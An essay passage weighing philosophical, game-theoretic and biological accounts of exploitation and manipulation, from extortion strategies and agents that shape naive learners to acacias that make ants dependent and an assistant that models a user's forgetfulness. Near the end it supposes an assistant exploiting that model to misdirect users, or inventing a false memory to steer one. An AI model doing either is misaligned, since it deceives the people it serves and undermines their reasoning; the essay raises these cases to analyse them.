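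*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard examples of exploitation give valid consent, and that if such consent makes a deal permissible, these deals aren't wrong. This argument is weaker when the target doesn't know there is a deal. A player who works out the extortioner's rule and decides to cooperate has arguably consented to the split, but a naive learner hasn't, because it treats the extortioner as part of its environment and never considers the terms.

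According to the economist John Roemer, group A exploits group B if A dominates B and B's withdrawal would make B better off and A worse off. Whether this holds depends on the baseline, which is what B could take with it. Feudal serfs would have been better off leaving with just their own land and labour. To show that capitalists exploit workers, Roemer instead imagines the workers leaving with an equal share of all transferable property.

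Roemer was writing about groups in a society, but whether extortion counts as exploitation also depends on what the target could take if it left. If it could take only its security level of 1, it would be worse off than with the 1.91 it gets under extortion, so the extortioner doesn't exploit it. If it could take half of what the two can produce together, it would get 3 and be better off, so the extortioner does exploit it.

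### Engaging or bypassing the target's reasoning

These accounts of exploitation focus on the terms the target ends up with, while philosophers who study manipulation look at how one agent influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several theories, including the view that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version of this view in which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The adversary that steered people's choices by timing their rewards fits this description, since the participants couldn't see what the squares they didn't choose would have earned. An extortioner, however, doesn't need to hide anything and may do better if the target knows its rule is fixed.

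The main problem with this theory is how to define "bypass". If it means avoiding all conscious thought, nagging and guilt trips aren't manipulation, although most people would say they are. If it means any non-rational influence, it includes dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking, which hardly seem manipulative.

On another theory, manipulation is trickery that leads someone into a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. This theory covers the sender in the ultimatum game that makes its offers look random, but it again leaves out nagging. On a third theory, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers extortion and the stubborn automaton, which both leave the other agent worse off if it refuses, though most of the theory's supporters apply it only to some kinds of manipulation.

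In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition is the closest to the kinds of influence that game theorists and biologists study. But someone who reminds a forgetful friend about an appointment is also responding to a weakness, so the definition needs to distinguish playing on a weakness from making up for it.

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to act on reasons, rather than bypassing it, and intentionally make people respond less well to the reasons they really have. The sender that looks random succeeds only because the receiver carefully updates its beliefs, and it leads the receiver to accept offers that it has good reason to reject. A truthful reminder instead helps people respond better to the reasons they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach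 still has to specify which reasons count, for example whether they include moral reasons or only the person's own interests.

### Five tests

These debates suggest five questions to ask about any case of influence:

- **Harm:** Is the target worse off than it would be without the influence, or only worse off than it would be under a fair deal?
- **Division:** How do the parties share what they gain together?
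- **Two-way influence:** Can the target change what the influencer does?
- **Acceptance:** Would the target go along with the influence if it understood it?
- **Reasoning:** Does the influence work through the target's grasp of its real situation, or around it?

The table applies them to four cases from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The stubborn automaton's target is the more powerful player who adapts to it. In mutual shaping, each agent is both influencer and target.

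| | Alternating against tit-for-two-tats | Stubborn automaton | Extortion by a factor of 3 | Successful mutual shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Influencer's average** | 4 | 4 | 3.73 | 3 |
| **Target's average** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.91 | 3 |
| **Target worse off than with mutual defection?** | No | No | No | No |
| **Target worse off than with mutual cooperation?** | Yes, by 1.5 | Yes, by 1.5 | Yes, by 1.09 | No |
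| **Target's share of the joint gain over mutual defection** | 14% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| **Can the target change the terms?** | Only by changing its own rule | Only by committing first | Only if the extortioner can adapt | Yes |
| **Would it accept them if it understood?** | No | Yes, once the automaton is fixed | Yes, if the rule is fixed | Probably |
| **Is its reasoning engaged?** | No | Yes | Yes, unless it is a naive learner | Partly, through learning |

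The stubborn automaton's target gets the same payoff as a tit-for-two-tats player facing an opponent who alternates, but only the tit-for-two-tats player could do better by changing its strategy. If it switched to tit-for-tat, it would retaliate sooner, its opponent would do best to cooperate, and both would get 3. The automaton's target is already playing its best response, and understanding the automaton better wouldn't help it. The player with the limited memory is also the automaton, not its target. Under a cooperative account that considers only the division of gains, both cases are equally unfair. Only the tests of acceptance and reasoning show that the alternating opponent is taking advantage of a limit, while the automaton is using its own inflexibility as a threat.

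The three accounts differ most sharply on extortion. In game theory, the target plays its best response and gets more than its security level, although the extortioner does steer it. If the alternative is mutual defection, an evolutionary biologist could call the relationship mutualism, since both sides gain. They would also expect extortion to spread among constant cooperators until extortioners became common, and to lose out to win-stay/lose-shift. On a cooperative account, extortion would be exploitation, because the extortioner takes three-quarters of the gain and leaves the target no say in the terms. The accounts differ mainly because they use different baselines for harm, and the target gains relative to the mutual-defection payoff of 1 but loses relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3.

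Tit-for-tat would be acceptable under all three accounts, even though it also steers the other player. Both players can earn 3 points a round, and the strategy would still work if the opponent understood it perfectly. Players who use generous strategies, or other "partner" strategies in the technical sense, also don't use their influence to get more than an equal share.

Successful mutual shaping passes most of the tests when we consider only the two agents involved, but it may not when we consider the whole group. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, cooperation between shapers depended on the presence of naive learners, whom the shapers extorted. Philosophers distinguish exploitation in a single transaction from structural exploitation, in which the rules of a system unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. Two shapers can treat each other fairly while both benefit from a system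 that is bad for naive learners. Selection might also remove those learners, which could make cooperation less robust.

### Acacias that make ants dependent on them

Some acacias in Mexico and Central America house ants that defend them. According to *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants*, the trees provide hollow thorns to nest in, nectar for the workers and protein-rich food for the larvae. In return, the ants attack plant-eating animals and competing plants.

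Most sweet foods that ants eat contain sucrose, which they need the enzyme invertase to digest. Yong (2013), in *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*, describes the biologist Martin Heil's discovery that adult workers of the acacia ant *Pseudomyrmex ferrugineus* have no working invertase, although their larvae do. The acacia's nectar contains invertase and no sucrose, so the workers can live on it. At first this looked like an ordinary adaptation to diet.

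In *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014), Heil and colleagues tested whether the tree itself disables the ants' enzyme. They found that chitinase, one of the main proteins in the nectar, inhibits invertase from the ants' guts. It acted quickly even in cell-free gut fluid, which suggests that chitinase acts directly on invertase. A new worker that starts on nectar therefore can no longer use its own invertase and keeps feeding on the tree. Heil told Yong that the biochemists he consulted knew of no way for one of these enzymes to block the other, so the mechanism was still unexplained.

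The nectar influences the ant by changing what it can eat, and therefore what happens if it leaves, not by deceiving it or exploiting a mistake in its reasoning. The worker had more options before its first meal, but afterwards the tree provides the only sugar it can digest, so it is much better off staying. The acacia is like a buyer who had also arranged the burglary of the traveller's room, because it helped create the need that it then meets. An account that starts after the first meal would leave out the most important part of the influence, which is how the worker lost its other options.

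It is still unclear whether the ants lose overall. They never nest away from their host trees, so a colony with no tree would probably do very badly. A more useful comparison would be with a colony on a tree whose nectar lacked chitinase, but Heil and colleagues measured enzyme activity and diet, not the colonies' fitness. *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* (Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2015) says the change appears disadvantageous to the ant, at least for its chances of returning to a free-living life.

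The dependence may also help to keep the partnership going. Because the workers get their energy from the tree, they do better when it does, which favours ants that defend it. The ants also influence the tree, which benefits from continuing to feed them. In *Increased Host Investment in Extrafloral Nectar (EFN) Improves the Efficiency*, González-Teuber, Silva Bueno and colleagues (2012) studied trees in the field in both the dry and the rainy season and found that those that secreted more nectar attracted more ants and were better protected from plant-eating animals.

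The test of acceptance makes little sense for an ant, but we can ask whether selection would favour ants that avoided the effect. Heil says that new workers almost always have nectar as their first meal, because it is the closest food or because nest-mates feed it to them. A colony that fed them sucrose first might preserve their enzyme. Colonies may lack this habit because losing the enzyme does them little harm, because there is little other food on the tree, or because the necessary variation has never arisen.

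### Caterpillars that change their guards' behaviour

Caterpillars of the butterfly *Narathura japonica* produce a nutritious secretion for ants that protect them. *Lycaenid Caterpillar Secretions Manipulate Attendant Ant Behavior* (Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji, 2015) studied its effects on workers of the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*. Workers that had drunk it moved around less and were more likely to become aggressive when a caterpillar pushed out its tentacle organs. *Caterpillar treats and tricks ants by oozing spiked juice* (Science News) describes the aggression as intense and as a response to the caterpillar's alarm.

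The researchers also found less dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brains of ants that had consumed the secretion. To test whether this could explain the change in behaviour, they fed other ants reserpine, a drug that inhibits dopamine in fruit flies, and those ants also moved less. Hojo and colleagues concluded that the secretion makes ants stay with the caterpillar by changing how dopamine regulates their behaviour.

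The evidence that a fall in dopamine also causes the aggression is weaker, because the reserpine result concerns only movement. *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew* found the opposite relationship in another ant, *Lasius japonicus*. The more dopamine those workers received, the more aggressive they became towards a ladybird, and a drug that blocks dopamine reduced the effect. The two species may differ, but a fall in dopamine can't be a general explanation for why ants become guards.

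Sugar may also make ants more aggressive by giving them energy. *Nectar in Plant–Insect Mutualistic Relationships* suggests this as an alternative explanation to manipulation for ants that feed on plant nectar. The added energy would not easily explain why ants that drink the caterpillar's secretion move around less.

This influence literally bypasses the ant's decision-making, since a chemical changes its brain. But that doesn't determine whether the relationship is parasitic. Hojo and colleagues say it may be, unless the secretion gives the ants a net nutritional benefit. Ants that move around less may do less work for their colony, and the food would have to make up for any loss. Hojo told Kobe University he would like to study what the ants gain. Until someone measures this, evolutionary biologists can't say whether the caterpillar exploits the ants or rewards them for a service while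 making sure they provide it.

### Using a model of someone's limits to help them

An assistant that knows what a person tends to forget can remind them at the right moment. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated a user in a T-shaped maze that has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and turn towards the matching object at the top. At each step, every memory of the object disappears with the same probability, θ. The user does as well as it can with what it still remembers.

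A user with perfect memory looks at the object once and goes straight to the right place. If θ is 0.4, a single memory has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, so the user stays in the room to collect more. At 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, remembering is impossible, so the user guesses without looking. Each pattern is a sensible response to a particular degree of forgetfulness, though an observer who ignored memory might think the user irrational.

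The assistant doesn't know θ or what the user remembers, so it keeps a list of possible values of θ and, for each one, a sample of what the user might remember. After each user action, it gives more weight to the combinations that made that action likely. This is much like identifying an opponent from a list of possible types. The average error in its estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78.

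The researchers then trained an assistant, rewarding it when the user reached the goal. The assistant could do nothing, remind the user of what it had seen for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with θ of 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and suggestions, often just before they had to turn. Users with θ of 0.9 or more would soon forget a reminder, so it more often suggested a move.

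By the five tests, this looks like help. The user does better than it would alone, the user and assistant succeed together, and most users would presumably accept the assistance if they understood it. A reminder also lets the user reason from what it saw. But Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users, whose memories failed in exactly the way the assistant assumed. They acknowledge their model of memory is probably too simple for more sophisticated agents.

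The same model could support manipulation equally well. An assistant rewarded for sending users the wrong way would also need to estimate θ and would also do well to act just before the turn. The users who benefit most from a true reminder might be the easiest to mislead with a false one. The actual assistant is helpful because its designers rewarded it for the user's success and gave it only truthful hints to offer.

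A good aim doesn't always make influence acceptable. Suppose a user has never looked in a room, and the assistant falsely says it saw a ball there because a ball marks the correct turn. The user reaches the goal, so comparing payoffs reveals no problem. On Renzo's account this is still manipulation, since the user does the right thing for a false reason. A user who cares only about reaching the goal might accept the lie in advance, while another might object to an assistant that invents memories. The tests of acceptance and reasoning can therefore give different answers even when nobody loses points.

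People disagree in a similar way about nudges, which are subtle changes to how someone presents a choice, meant to help others choose better. Patients may be more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive rather than that 10% die. Some defenders argue that the surgeon has to present the figures in some way, so choosing the more persuasive way isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some bumping is inevitable on a crowded train, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, an assistant has to choose when to speak, but it is still responsible for what it chooses.

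Help can also create dependence. Zhu and colleagues' assistant gets its reward when the user reaches the goal, whether or not the user could have done so alone. In the simulation θ never changes, so relying on the assistant can't make the user's memory worse, but a real person might stop trying to remember. The ant depends on the acacia in a similar way, because the nectar both causes its enzyme deficiency and supplies the missing enzyme. An assistant's designers could check for this effect by testing how well people manage without it before and after a period of use.

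### Teaching a learner with limits

A teacher also uses a model of a pupil's limits. She may start with easy examples, repeat what the pupil is about to forget, and save complications for later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can teach a naive learner to cooperate by cooperating when the learner does and punishing it when it defects. A shaper may do the same at first but later exploit the learner's habit of cooperating, as in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment.

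Even an honest teacher may leave the learner with a habit that works only with that teacher. One learner might come to cooperate unconditionally while another learns tit-for-tat. Against a teacher who always returns cooperation, both average 3 points a round. If each then plays 200 rounds against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator gets nothing and the tit-for-tat player gets 199 points. Checking how the learner does with other partners is therefore a good way to distinguish teaching from training that mainly benefits the trainer.

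The test of acceptance is hard to apply to teaching, because a pupil often can't judge a lesson until she has learned from it. One could ask her afterwards whether she approves of the teacher's methods, but influence that changes what people value may also lead them to approve of that influence. Her approval is therefore better evidence if she has also become better able to manage without the teacher.
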